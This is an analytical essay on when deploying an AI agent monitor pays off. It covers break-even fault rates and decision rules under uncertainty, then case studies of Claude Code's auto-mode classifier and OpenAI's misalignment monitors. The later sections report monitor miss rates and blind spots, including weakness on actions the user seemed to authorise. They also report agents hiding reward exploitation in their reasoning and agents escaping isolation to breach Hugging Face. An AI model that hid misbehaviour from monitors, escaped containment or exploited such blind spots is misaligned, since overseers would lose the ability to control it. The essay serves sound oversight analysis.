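A sudden change in the number of alarms is another warning sign. At a fault rate of 1%, the company expects 585 alarms a month, and chance alone would rarely push the count below 515 or above 655. If the count reaches 700, staff should review a random sample of the alarms to see whether the fault rate or the FPR has risen.

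Some changes don't affect the alarms, such as a new kind of fault that the monitor can't detect. The company could check for these by reading 100 random sessions every month and repeating the full audit if it finds four or more faults. If the fault rate stayed at 1%, this would trigger an unnecessary audit in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 5%, there would be a 74% chance of triggering an audit in the first month.

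A monthly sample of 100 can't detect a fall below break-even, because most samples would contain at most one fault both before and after the fall. Even if a full year of samples contained no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate would be 0.25%, about twice the company's break-even rate. A company whose fault rate is near 1% can accept this, because the rate would have to fall eightfold before the monitor lost money, and the loss would then be small. A company close to break-even would need larger audits to know whether its monitor still makes money.

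## Choosing while the fault rate is still uncertain

A developer often has to decide whether to deploy a monitor before an audit has established the fault rate. Suppose the developer's staff have read the published rates and a few customer complaints, and think there is an 80% chance that 0.05% of sessions contain a fault and a 20% chance that 1% do. The monitor breaks even at 0.12%, so it would lose money in the first case and make money in the second.

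### Why the average belief is enough for a one-off choice

With the company's numbers, the gain formula simplifies to a straight line:

monthly gain = $4,505,000·π − $5,500

The net benefit of deploying the monitor is a straight-line function of the fault rate, so its average over the possible rates equals its value at the average rate. The company therefore only needs the mean of the possible rates, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and it should deploy if that mean is above the break-even rate π*.

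| Possible fault rate | Chance | Monthly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 80% | −$3,250 |
| 1% | 20% | $39,550 |
| **Mean: 0.24%** | | **$5,300** |

The company should deploy the monitor even though it will probably lose money. If the company considered only the likelier fault rate, it would leave the monitor off, giving up a one-in-five chance of gaining $39,550 a month to avoid a probable loss of $3,250.

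Critics object that this rule ignores the weight of the evidence, a complaint about Bayesian theory described in *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019). A second company might have found 120 faults in 50,000 audited sessions. Its mean fault rate is also 0.24%, so by this rule it makes the same choice as the first company, which guessed. But the first company may have good reason to audit further, while the second has little. If neither could ever revise its decision, it is hard to see what the first should do differently.

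### When the average misleads

The rule assumes that the monitor's TPR is the same whatever the fault rate, which may be false. The fault rate might turn out to be 1% because the agent has started making a new kind of mistake, which the monitor rarely catches. If the TPR were 30% in that case, the gain at 1% would fall from $39,550 to $9,550, and the expected gain would become a loss of $690 a month.

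Averaging each rate separately would hide this. Combining the mean TPR of 78% with the mean fault rate of 0.24% gives a predicted gain of $3,900. But the formula multiplies π by the TPR, and the mean of a product differs from the product of the means when the two quantities are correlated. The correct TPR to use with the mean fault rate is the share of all expected faults that the monitor catches, which is only 40% here. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by defining net benefit with the joint probability that a patient has the condition and tests positive, which corresponds to π·TPR.

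In this example, the company should deploy only if the monitor would catch at least 37% of faults in the high-rate case. The fault rate and the TPR can also rise together, as they would in a wave of attacks that all copy one well-known phrase. A developer should therefore ask why the fault rate might be high, as well as how high it might be.

A limit on reviews also makes the gain nonlinear in the fault rate. If staff can review only 200 alarms a month, the expected gain is about $1,370, while calculating the gain at the mean fault rate gives $1,730. The difference is small here, but it could reverse a close decision.

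Rare disasters alone don't invalidate the break-even rule. If the $500 saved by a true alarm came entirely from avoiding a 1 in 18,000 chance of losing $9 million, the average saving would be the same, and so would the break-even rate. But at 24 faults a month, the company would suffer such a disaster only about once in 60 years without a monitor. Staff could therefore run the monitor for a decade and see its costs without seeing any savings.

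A company worth $10 million would also have good reason to give a $9 million loss more weight than its dollar amount. Under logarithmic utility, a common model of risk aversion in which every halving of wealth is equally bad, the loss counts about 2.6 times as heavily. This raises b to about $1,280 and lowers the break-even rate to 0.048%, so the company should deploy at either of its two possible rates. Risk aversion would weaken the case for the monitor if a false alarm could cause the disaster, for example by stopping a client's payroll.

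Sadatsafavi and colleagues note that net benefit assumes a risk-neutral decision-maker. How to treat risk aversion is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four challenges to the theory that people ought to maximise expected utility.

The weight a developer gives to disasters belongs in the costs, not in the fault rate. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), a study of AI code review, separates the two. In that study, the estimated probability that a patch fails may depend on the assumed failure rate, while the costs of wrong approvals and rejections only set the threshold for acting. A manager who raised the company's fault rate estimate from 0.24% to 5% "to be safe" would expect 450 true alarms a month and, when about 22 arrived, might conclude that the monitor was broken.

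### Choosing with only a range

Some developers would not trust 80% or any other probability, and would say only that the fault rate lies between a lower bound L and an upper bound U. Economists call this ambiguity. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that it ever arises. He argues that people can always assign probabilities, and must, because every rule for choosing without them is terrible. The main rules have serious flaws, but they need so little information that a developer can easily try them.

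If the monitor's net gain is positive at both ends of the range of fault rates, the developer should deploy it, because the gain is linear in the fault rate and so is positive at every rate in between. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, reports a consensus among decision theorists that nobody should choose an option when another is at least as good in every possible state and better in some. A forum post, *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, describes a related rule called maximality, which prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability distribution you consider possible. For a range of fault rates, this is the same test as checking both ends, because the mean of any distribution over the range lies inside it.

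A range of 0.3% to 2.3%, like the one from the audit that found five faults, passes easily. Both ends are below 15.9%, so the monitor is also better than reviewing every session. A range of 0.05% to 1% fails at the lower end, so maximality allows either choice.

The company may not need to resolve the disagreement about the fault rate, because its strict threshold, with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 1%, breaks even at a fault rate of 0.043%. It gains $250 a month at a fault rate of 0.05% and $33,500 at 1%. It is also better under the original 80/20 beliefs, with an expected gain of $6,900 instead of $5,300. Changing the threshold is probably cheaper than settling an argument about the fault rate. Except where stated, the rest of this section assumes that the company can't change the threshold.

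### Minimax regret

An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best option at the true fault rate. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Let s be the slope of the gain line, so that the gain at any rate is s·(π − π*). If the company deploys, its regret is largest when the rate is L, where it loses s·(π* − L). If it doesn't deploy, its regret is largest at U, where it misses a gain of s·(U − π*). Deploying therefore has the smaller maximum regret when

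U − π* > π* − L, or (L + U)/2 > π*

In other words, the company deploys if the midpoint of the range is above break-even. For a range of 0.05% to 1%, the midpoint is 0.525%, and the maximum regret is $3,250 for deploying and $39,550 for not deploying.

Manski also considers a planner who can split a population between two treatments. Under his formula, the company would run the monitor on about 92% of its sessions, which lowers the maximum regret from $3,250 to $3,000. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) explains that the minimax-regret choice is always a split when either option could be the better one. For this company, the benefit of splitting is too small to justify much effort.

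The best argument for minimax regret is that it compares the two possible mistakes by size without needing probabilities. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) calls it a reasonable choice when a prior is hard to form.

The standard objection is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the company's range for the fault rate is 0 to 0.24%. The midpoint is just below break-even, so the company leaves its monitor off. A vendor then offers a monitor that catches every fault and never raises a false alarm, for $0.60 a session. The table shows how this offer changes the maximum regrets.

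| Option | Gain at 0% | Gain at 0.24% | Maximum regret before the offer | Maximum regret after the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | $0 | $0 | $5,312 | $6,000 |
| Company's monitor | −$5,500 | $5,312 | $5,500 | $5,500 |
| Vendor's monitor | −$6,000 | $6,000 | – | $6,000 |

The company turns down the vendor's monitor, but because of the offer it now deploys its own. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) calls such reversals very widespread under minimax regret, and notes that theorists have recognised the weakness since Leonard Savage's original 1951 paper. Defenders of the rule can reply that the offer revealed a larger gain that the company could miss. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) adopts a weaker requirement, under which adding an option must leave the choice between the others unchanged only if the new option is never strictly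 the best. The vendor's monitor is the best option at 0.24%, so the reversal doesn't violate this requirement.

In practice, the upper end of the range is a bigger problem, because it affects the result most and is often the least certain number. A company that couldn't rule out any fault rate from 0 to 100% would review every session, because that has a maximum regret of $100,000, compared with about $500,000 for the monitor.

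*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) gives a real example of an option that looks better because less is known about it. Judges in Utah had sentenced 11% of a group of young offenders to confinement. Of those confined, 23% committed no new offence within two years, compared with 41% of the others. If nothing is assumed about how either group would have done under the other sentence, confining everyone has the smaller maximum regret, 0.45 against 0.55, because nobody knows how confinement would have affected the other 89%. Comparing maximum regret can favour an untried monitor for the same reason.

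The range should therefore come from evidence about the developer's own agent. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes how a planner who follows minimax regret should treat an experiment that may not apply to the population of interest. If the possible bias is small compared with the sampling error, the planner acts on the result as if it were unbiased. If the bias is larger, the planner mixes the options, and if it is severe, the planner ignores the data. Published fault rates run from under 0.01% to about 41%, so another developer's rate may well be biased enough that the planner should ignore it.

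A developer might instead treat every rate in the range as equally likely. The mean is then the midpoint, so the decision is the same as under minimax regret. But which possibilities count as equally likely depends on how the developer describes them. For a range from one in a million to 1%, the company deploys if it spreads belief evenly over the rates, which gives a mean of 0.5%, but not if it spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude, which gives a mean of 0.11%. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) similarly objects that splitting one possible state into two duplicates can reverse a choice based on equal probabilities. Duplicating a state doesn't affect minimax regret, because the maximum regret stays the same.

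### Worst-case reasoning

The maximin rule is to choose the option with the best worst outcome. Measuring costs as the shortfall from a free and perfect monitor, as in the cost curves, an unmonitored session costs π·b on average. A monitored one costs

π·(1−TPR)·b + (1−π)·FPR·c + k

For the company, these costs are $500·π without the monitor and $49.50·π + $0.55 with it. Both rise with the fault rate, so each option costs the most when the fault rate is at U, the upper end of its range. At that rate, the monitor is cheaper whenever U is above π*. If U is 1%, the worst-case monthly cost is $50,000 without the monitor and $10,450 with it. The condition would be different for a monitor that caught over 99.9% of faults, because its cost would fall as faults became more common.

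The maximin rule suits a company that one very bad month could bankrupt, but it is too cautious for most others. If the fault rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.13%, a company following the rule would deploy the monitor to save about $360 in the worst case, at the risk of losing $5,500 if there were no faults. *Econometrics For Decision Making* cites Savage's description of the rule as "ultrapessimistic".

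Maximin is also easy to misapply. If the company looks only at its gain compared with having no monitor, the worst case of deploying is a loss of $3,250 at a fault rate of 0.05%, and the worst case of not deploying is zero, so it would leave the monitor off. That calculation leaves out the damage from the faults, which someone worried about the worst case should care about most. Regret is the same whether the company measures total losses or gains over having no monitor, because it depends only on differences between the options at each fault rate.

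For a fault-rate range of 0.05% to 1%, minimax regret and maximin both favour deploying. The two rules disagree when U is above break-even but the range's midpoint is below it. In that case, the gain at stake for the company is at most about $5,500 a month.

### What it is worth to find out

If the company could learn the true rate before deciding, it would switch the monitor off at 0.05% and save $3,250 a month. There is an 80% chance of this, so perfect knowledge is worth about $2,600 a month. This is the expected value of perfect information, an idea that *Using social values in the prioritization of research* credits to Raiffa and Schlaifer:

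EVPI = E[gain of the best option] − gain of the option with the best expected gain = $7,910 − $5,312

Information has value only if it could change the decision. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) makes this point about agents that can spend resources to diagnose what has disrupted their plan. Diagnosis has value only if the agent believes the truth could lie on either side of the threshold for changing the plan, and total uncertainty is a poor guide to how much value it has. A company that believed its fault rate was anywhere between 0.5% and 10% would be very uncertain, but learning the exact rate would not change its choice between this monitor, no monitor and full review.

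Sadatsafavi and colleagues calculated the EVPI for a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. In a sample of 500 patients, using the model had a slightly higher net benefit than treating everyone aggressively, but treating everyone was better in 24% of the resampled data sets. The EVPI was 0.0005 per patient, which, with 800,000 heart attacks a year in the United States, is equivalent to correctly identifying 400 more high-risk patients a year. Using the model for now was the best policy, but they considered collecting more data justifiable too.

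A real audit gives only imperfect information. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) define the expected value of sample information as the expected gain from deciding after seeing the data instead of before. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024) extends the idea to tests of clinical prediction models.

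Suppose the company audits 500 random sessions at $10 each. If it finds no faults or only one, its mean estimate of the fault rate falls below break-even, to 0.05% or 0.09% respectively, and it should switch the monitor off. If it finds two, the mean rises to 0.49%, and it should deploy. The audit finds at least two faults 96% of the time if the true rate is 1%, and less than 3% of the time if it is 0.05%. On average, following this rule is worth $2,215 a month more than deploying without an audit.

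| Sessions audited | Cost | Value per month | Net value over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000 | $0 | −$1,000 |
| 300 | $3,000 | $1,850 | $19,200 |
| 500 | $5,000 | $2,215 | $21,600 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $2,540 | $20,500 |

An audit of 100 sessions is worthless here, because the company would deploy the monitor even after a clean result, which would leave the mean fault rate at 0.13%, just above break-even. The audit of 500 sessions pays for itself in the third month, so it wouldn't be worth the cost if the company expected to replace its agent in six weeks.

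A simpler rule is to deploy if the audit finds any fault. It is worth a little less, about $1,970 a month, but a company that distrusted its 80/20 beliefs might prefer it. Manski shows that the regret of a decision rule is the probability of a mistake times the loss it causes. If 0.05% and 1% are the only possible rates, requiring two faults has a maximum regret of about $1,570 a month, because the audit may find fewer than two faults when the true rate is 1%. Requiring only one fault reduces the maximum regret to $720.

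These values would be lower if the company could change its threshold. With a choice of the four thresholds from the earlier example, perfect knowledge of the fault rate would be worth only about $1,330 a month, because the strict threshold does fairly well at both rates.

### Learning by deploying

An audit is one of several ways to learn about the fault rate. The table compares the first month of four plans. "Faults seen" is the average number of faults that staff would confirm. The shadow-mode plan runs the monitor on every session but has staff check only 100 of its alarms.

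| Plan | Gain at 0.05% | Gain at 1% | Expected gain | Faults seen at 0.05% | Faults seen at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit 500 sessions, monitor off | −$5,000 | −$5,000 | −$5,000 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Shadow mode | −$1,500 | −$1,500 | −$1,500 | 0.9 | 15 |
| Deploy on 10% of sessions | −$325 | $3,955 | $530 | 0.45 | 9 |
| Deploy on all sessions | −$3,250 | $39,550 | $5,300 | 4.5 | 90 |

With the 80/20 beliefs, full deployment is clearly best because it has the highest expected gain and also provides the most information. Shadow mode makes little sense for this company, because a false alarm only takes up staff time, and staff would have to spend that time in shadow mode too to learn anything. At a fault rate of 1%, the company would give up $39,550 for each month it waited. For a similar reason, *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, which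 deals with tests of toxic chemicals, considers how long testing takes as well as how much it costs.

A small rollout makes more sense when the company thinks the higher fault rate is less likely. If it gave the 1% rate only a 5% chance, the mean would be 0.10%, and a company that could choose only once would leave the monitor off. But deploying on 10% of sessions for a month would lose only about $110 on average. If the company then expanded the rollout only after three or more true alarms, it would make the right choice about 99% of the time at either rate. The trial is worth the expected loss because, if the rate were 1%, the monitor would be worth $39,550 in every later month. The mean-rate rule applies only when the company can't learn from its first decision and revise it.

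Staff can't find missed faults by checking alarms, but they don't need to know about them to choose between deploying the monitor and leaving the agent unchecked. By checking alarms, they learn π·TPR, the share of sessions that are both faulty and flagged, which the company misestimated when it averaged π and TPR separately. They need to know about missed faults only to decide whether to review every session or improve the monitor.

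A company that leaves the monitor off learns almost nothing about the fault rate unless staff audit random sessions or users happen to report faults. If leaving it off is the wrong choice, the company could lose $39,550 every month and never notice, whereas a company that wrongly deploys the monitor will find out within a month, at a cost of about $3,250. Any decision to leave the monitor off should therefore include a date for the next audit.

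### When alarms act on the agent

Shadow mode is more useful when an alarm would undo the agent's work or restart the agent, because false alarms would then spoil good sessions. The developer can measure the PPV without that damage, but can't observe whether the agent would have recovered if the alarm had been acted on.

Jain and Vedam advise developers to measure how much a perfect alarm could gain before measuring the monitor's accuracy. If the possible gain is small, they recommend collecting more evidence or trying another intervention, without concluding that the monitor's signal is useless. They also warn that a result for one kind of restart doesn't apply to another.

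Replaying recorded sessions can supply some of the missing evidence. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) studied agents that a monitor can call in to repair a program after its environment changes. It replayed ten-day deployments and varied only what triggered the call. In a task of scaling computer services up and down, the programs achieved 0.63 of their full value with no calls, 0.74 when their built-in checks made the calls, and 0.89 when a general monitor did. With two weaker models making the repairs, Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, the general monitor raised the value only from 0.38 to 0.46 and 0.47, because the repairs rarely worked.

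The researchers could make this comparison because they had recordings of the repairs. A company that has only run its monitor in shadow mode has none, so it needs a staged rollout in which it randomly chooses which sessions the monitor may interrupt.

In the earlier example, rollbacks had a recovery rate of 18% and a disruption rate of 2%. If the agent normally fails in 2% of sessions, they would lower its success rate by 1.6 percentage points. With 1,000 monitored sessions and 9,000 unmonitored ones, the 95% margin of error on the difference in success rate is about 1.2 points, so a month would probably be enough to detect the drop. The trial would result in about 16 fewer successful sessions, compared with 160 fewer under full deployment.

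### A stopping rule

Before deploying, the company should write down the result that would make it switch the monitor off. False alarms and running the monitor cost about $5,500 a month, so it needs 11 true alarms a month to break even. Staff would confirm at least 11 in fewer than 1% of months if the fault rate is 0.05%, but in almost every month if the fault rate is 1%.

Switching the monitor off as soon as one month brings fewer than 11 true alarms would still be too hasty. A monitor that averaged 15 true alarms a month would earn the company about $2,000 a month, but it would have a 78% chance of falling below 11 at least once in a year. If the company waited three months and required 33 in total, the chance of wrongly switching this monitor off would be about 3%. The company should also fix the length of the trial in advance, so that it doesn't keep extending a failing trial until a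 good month comes along.

### Guaranteeing a false alarm rate instead

A developer could try to leave the fault rate aside and promise only that the monitor will rarely disturb fault-free sessions. This resembles Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's approach to hypothesis testing, in which you limit the probability of a false positive and then look for the test that catches the most real cases.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply the idea to language models. A second model scores the output for safety as it appears, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer needs labelled outputs from the same distribution as real use. If k of n sound outputs would trigger a false alarm, the threshold is acceptable for a limit of ε when

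(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

With a limit of 5%, the company could accept up to four false alarms in 99 sound sessions. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can still lead to a false positive rate above 5%. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but it usually needs more data and catches fewer faults.

The guarantee still holds if only the fault rate changes, but it can fail when new kinds of sound session appear, as seems to have happened in Gao's test on AgentDojo.

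Limiting a monitor's false alarm rate doesn't determine what share of faults it catches. At a false alarm rate of about 30% on mathematics problems, Schirmer and colleagues' monitors caught over 90% of wrong solutions when a specialised model scored each step, but about 50% when they used the probabilities that the solving model had assigned to its own words. The developer can limit missed faults instead, but then can't control the false alarm rate.

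It also doesn't determine the PPV. In the same experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. If a monitor had an FPR of 10% and caught 60% of each model's wrong solutions, 40% of its alarms would be correct for Claude and 94% for Mistral.

Medical trials usually limit false positives to 5% and false negatives to 10–20%. Manski criticises these limits because they have no theoretical justification and ignore how serious each mistake is. The same criticism applies to an FPR limit for a monitor. The best FPR for the company ranged from 1% to 20% depending on the fault rate, so a developer who picks 5% out of habit is implicitly assuming a fault rate.

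A false positive rate of at most 5% limits the company's expected loss to $5,500 a month. That makes a trial safer to start, but the company still has to count true alarms to find out whether the monitor is worth keeping.

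## Two monitors in use at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both run monitors on real work, but neither has published a reliable fault rate for its agents. Anthropic has published error rates for the classifier that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code's auto mode. OpenAI has said more about how its internal monitoring works, what it costs and how staff respond to an alarm.

### How accurate Claude Code's classifier is

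Anthropic introduced auto mode in Claude Code in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August. In this mode, the agent can read and search files, and edit those inside the project folder, without a check. Claude Code sends all other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, to the classifier.

The classifier's false positive rate of 0.4% per action comes from about 40 false blocks in Anthropic's 10,000 real tool calls, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. Its 17% miss rate is much less certain because it comes from nine misses in 52 real overreaching actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% miss rate for the first stage alone doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.

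The 52 actions also exclude any that nobody noticed, because Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. If the classifier is more likely to miss the unnoticed actions, its real miss rate is above 17%.

On 1,000 artificially generated attempts at data theft, the classifier missed only 5.7%. Real actions are harder to classify. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. The artificial thefts probably include few cases like this, where the user has agreed to a task but not to how the agent does it, which may explain why the classifier does better on them.

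The classifier's likelihood ratio is about 207, more than ten times that of the company's monitor in the invented example. But Anthropic doesn't report what share of actions is dangerous. If one in 1,000 were, about 17% of blocks would be correct, and if one in 10,000 were, only 2% would be. Uncertainty about the miss rate has little effect on the PPV. At one dangerous action in 1,000, any miss rate from 9% to 30% gives a PPV between 15% and 19%.

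Such a low PPV may be acceptable because a false block usually leads to just one retry. Suppose a developer considers stopping a dangerous action to be worth 100 retries. Ignoring the running cost, the classifier is then worth using if more than about one action in 21,000 is dangerous. The first stage alone would be worth using if more than about one in 1,100 were dangerous. It catches more dangerous actions than the full classifier, but under the same assumptions it would be the better choice only if more than about 0.8% of actions were dangerous.

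Anthropic has changed the classifier since it published those rates. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to strengthen the classifier. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old one caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, although Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to real traffic. Anthropic doesn't give a new FPR with these results, so it's unclear whether the new version also blocks more harmless actions.

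### False blocks over a whole session

If errors are independent and occur at Anthropic's rate, about a third of sessions with 100 harmless actions contain a false block. The software company Gusto found a block in only about 10% of its sessions. False blocks alone would produce that figure if each session had 26 harmless actions.

Besides clustered errors, one possible reason is that Gusto's sessions are short. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) describes a Gusto engineer who works in bursts of about twenty minutes. Another possible reason is that many actions never reach the classifier. If only 40 of 100 actions reached it, the chance of a false block would be 15%.

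Vorwerck, who writes for Anthropic, calls the 10% block rate evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The rate can't show either, because it includes both correct and false blocks. Gusto would have to read a sample of the blocked actions to find out how many were dangerous.

### The comparison with human approval

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, people refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Using both checks would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

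Planting commands is a good way to measure a TPR when real faults are rare. It let Anthropic know which prompts were dangerous, compare people and the classifier on the same commands, and see attention fall as sessions went on. But it can't measure how often dangerous commands occur in real use, because Anthropic chose to plant one per session. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the study gives a TPR for people but no FPR.

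The planted commands were probably easier for the classifier than many real ones, because they were clearly dangerous and the testers had presumably asked for nothing like them. Most of the real actions the classifier missed were ones that the user's request seemed to authorize. Users know best what they meant by a request, so the gap between the classifier and an attentive user is likely to be smaller on those actions.

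In real use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The difference suggests that people review a few important questions more carefully than dozens of routine ones, although they may reject many plans for being poor rather than dangerous.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures aren't fault rates for ordinary use, because Anthropic examined only sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade the harm.

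Unequal flagging rates alone could produce such a difference. Suppose the pipeline finds six serious cases among 10,000 manual sessions and six among 10,000 auto mode sessions, but flags 100 manual sessions and 260 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Serious cases would then make up 6% of flagged manual sessions and 2.3% of flagged auto mode sessions, even though the two modes were equally safe.

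Users also choose their own mode. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure, where mistakes do the most damage. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm no matter how carefully people review them.

How much a monitor adds also depends on how the agent behaves without it. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 attacks, ten times each, that planted hostile instructions in material the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks switched off, an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, which is less than one attack in 720, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, a comparable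 review mode cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, or by about 95 attacks in 720. The monitor in Codex therefore made a much larger difference, even though Claude was much safer in this test. OpenAI has since released a new version of that monitor.

### A stress test on ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, obtained far worse results. They gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but other things were not, such as which objects the agent could change. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the tasks were cleaning up code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old build files. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. BestHub gives these counts:

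| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe actions** | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| **Safe actions** | 22 | 89 | 111 |

Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It blocked the other 19.0%, along with 19.8% of the safe actions. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 1, so in these tasks a block was no evidence that an action was unsafe.

Part of the problem was that Claude Code didn't send 93 of the actions (36.8%) to the classifier, because they were edits inside the project folder. Anthropic exempts such edits because users can review them through version control. But the classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it checked, missing 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocking 31.9% of the safe ones.

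The classifier seems to have responded more to how dangerous an action looked than to what the user had authorised. BestHub reports that its miss rate fell from 94.4% to 77.6% when actions affected broad groups of objects instead of single ones. In tasks with higher stakes, its false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. This fits Anthropic's finding that the classifier is better at detecting danger than consent.

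Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the difference in workload, and both sets of figures can be right. Suppose auto mode has an FPR of 19.8% on ambiguous harmless actions, as in the stress test, and never blocks clear ones. An overall FPR of 0.4% in ordinary work would then mean that 2% of harmless actions are ambiguous. Similarly, if the classifier catches every clear case of overreach, a miss rate of 17% would mean that about a fifth of Anthropic's 52 actions were as hard as the stress test's.

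The two studies also labelled faults differently. Anthropic's 52 faults were actions that people had objected to. In the stress test, the language model Claude Opus labelled the actions and people checked the labels, so some of the misses may be cases that reasonable users would disagree about.

A developer whose users write vague requests about shared systems should expect more errors than Anthropic reports. If 10% of harmless actions were ambiguous instead of 2%, the FPR would be about 2%. Even if the classifier still caught 83% of dangerous actions, its PPV would fall from 17% to 4% when one action in 1,000 is dangerous.

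For work that consists entirely of such requests, a classifier with a likelihood ratio of 1 is never the best option. The developer should either have a person approve the actions or require users to name exactly what the agent may change. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems. Since the stress test, it has also given the classifier more information about the code repository, which may help with some of these tasks.

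### OpenAI's layers and its random sample

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four automated layers, followed by a human response. Probes of a model's internal activity pass suspicious cases to a reviewing model, and NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI accepts many false alarms from the probes. If the reviewing model also finds a case suspicious, an investigating agent reads more of the record and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, the layer that checks network logs then decides whether to alert a person.

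OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag to the reviewing model. According to Diario TI, it does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The sample adds little to the number of faults caught. If the probes caught 90% of faults, the sample would raise the share reaching the reviewer only to 90.5%. It is mainly useful for auditing sessions without an alarm. Each fault found in the sample represents about 20 in the unflagged activity.

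This audit depends on the reviewer's accuracy. If the reviewer recognises only half of the faults in the sample, OpenAI's estimate of how many faults the probes miss will be half the true number. False alarms could distort the estimate even more. If one unflagged session in 10,000 contained a fault and the reviewer had an FPR of 1%, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every fault in the sample. OpenAI would have to investigate those alarms before counting them as faults.

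The sample also doesn't cover the work OpenAI considers most sensitive. Reinforcement learning (RL) training runs of its most advanced models, and all internal use of Codex, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. To learn what the reviewer misses there, OpenAI would need to check sessions the reviewer had cleared.

Changing a model's reward when a monitor flags a training sample could also lower the monitor's TPR as training continues, because the model would have an incentive to avoid alarms. An earlier test would then overstate the TPR. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit flaws in their rewards while concealing this in their reasoning. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a sample.

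### The replay of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its strengthened monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped isolation, which was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the real incident.

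Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff should pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. If the alert had taken 15 minutes to reach them, they would have stopped the agents a little over an hour after the escape. Even if they had taken ten times as long to respond, they could have protected Hugging Face.

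However, the replay is weak evidence about the TPR. It covers one incident, and OpenAI had strengthened the monitors in response to it. A monitor with a TPR of 5% would have a one in 20 chance of catching a single case, so one success in one trial puts the 95% lower limit at 5%. The replay also doesn't measure the FPR, since a system that raised an alarm on every run would have passed. Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that there is no published independent validation.

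A real incident in September is better evidence, because OpenAI hadn't designed the monitors with it in mind. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the incident doesn't show what share of incidents the monitors catch, because OpenAI may never learn of the ones they miss.

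The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days in response to the September alarm. A developer who estimates b, the net gain from a true alarm, should subtract the losses caused by such a response from the harm prevented.

### What the monitoring costs

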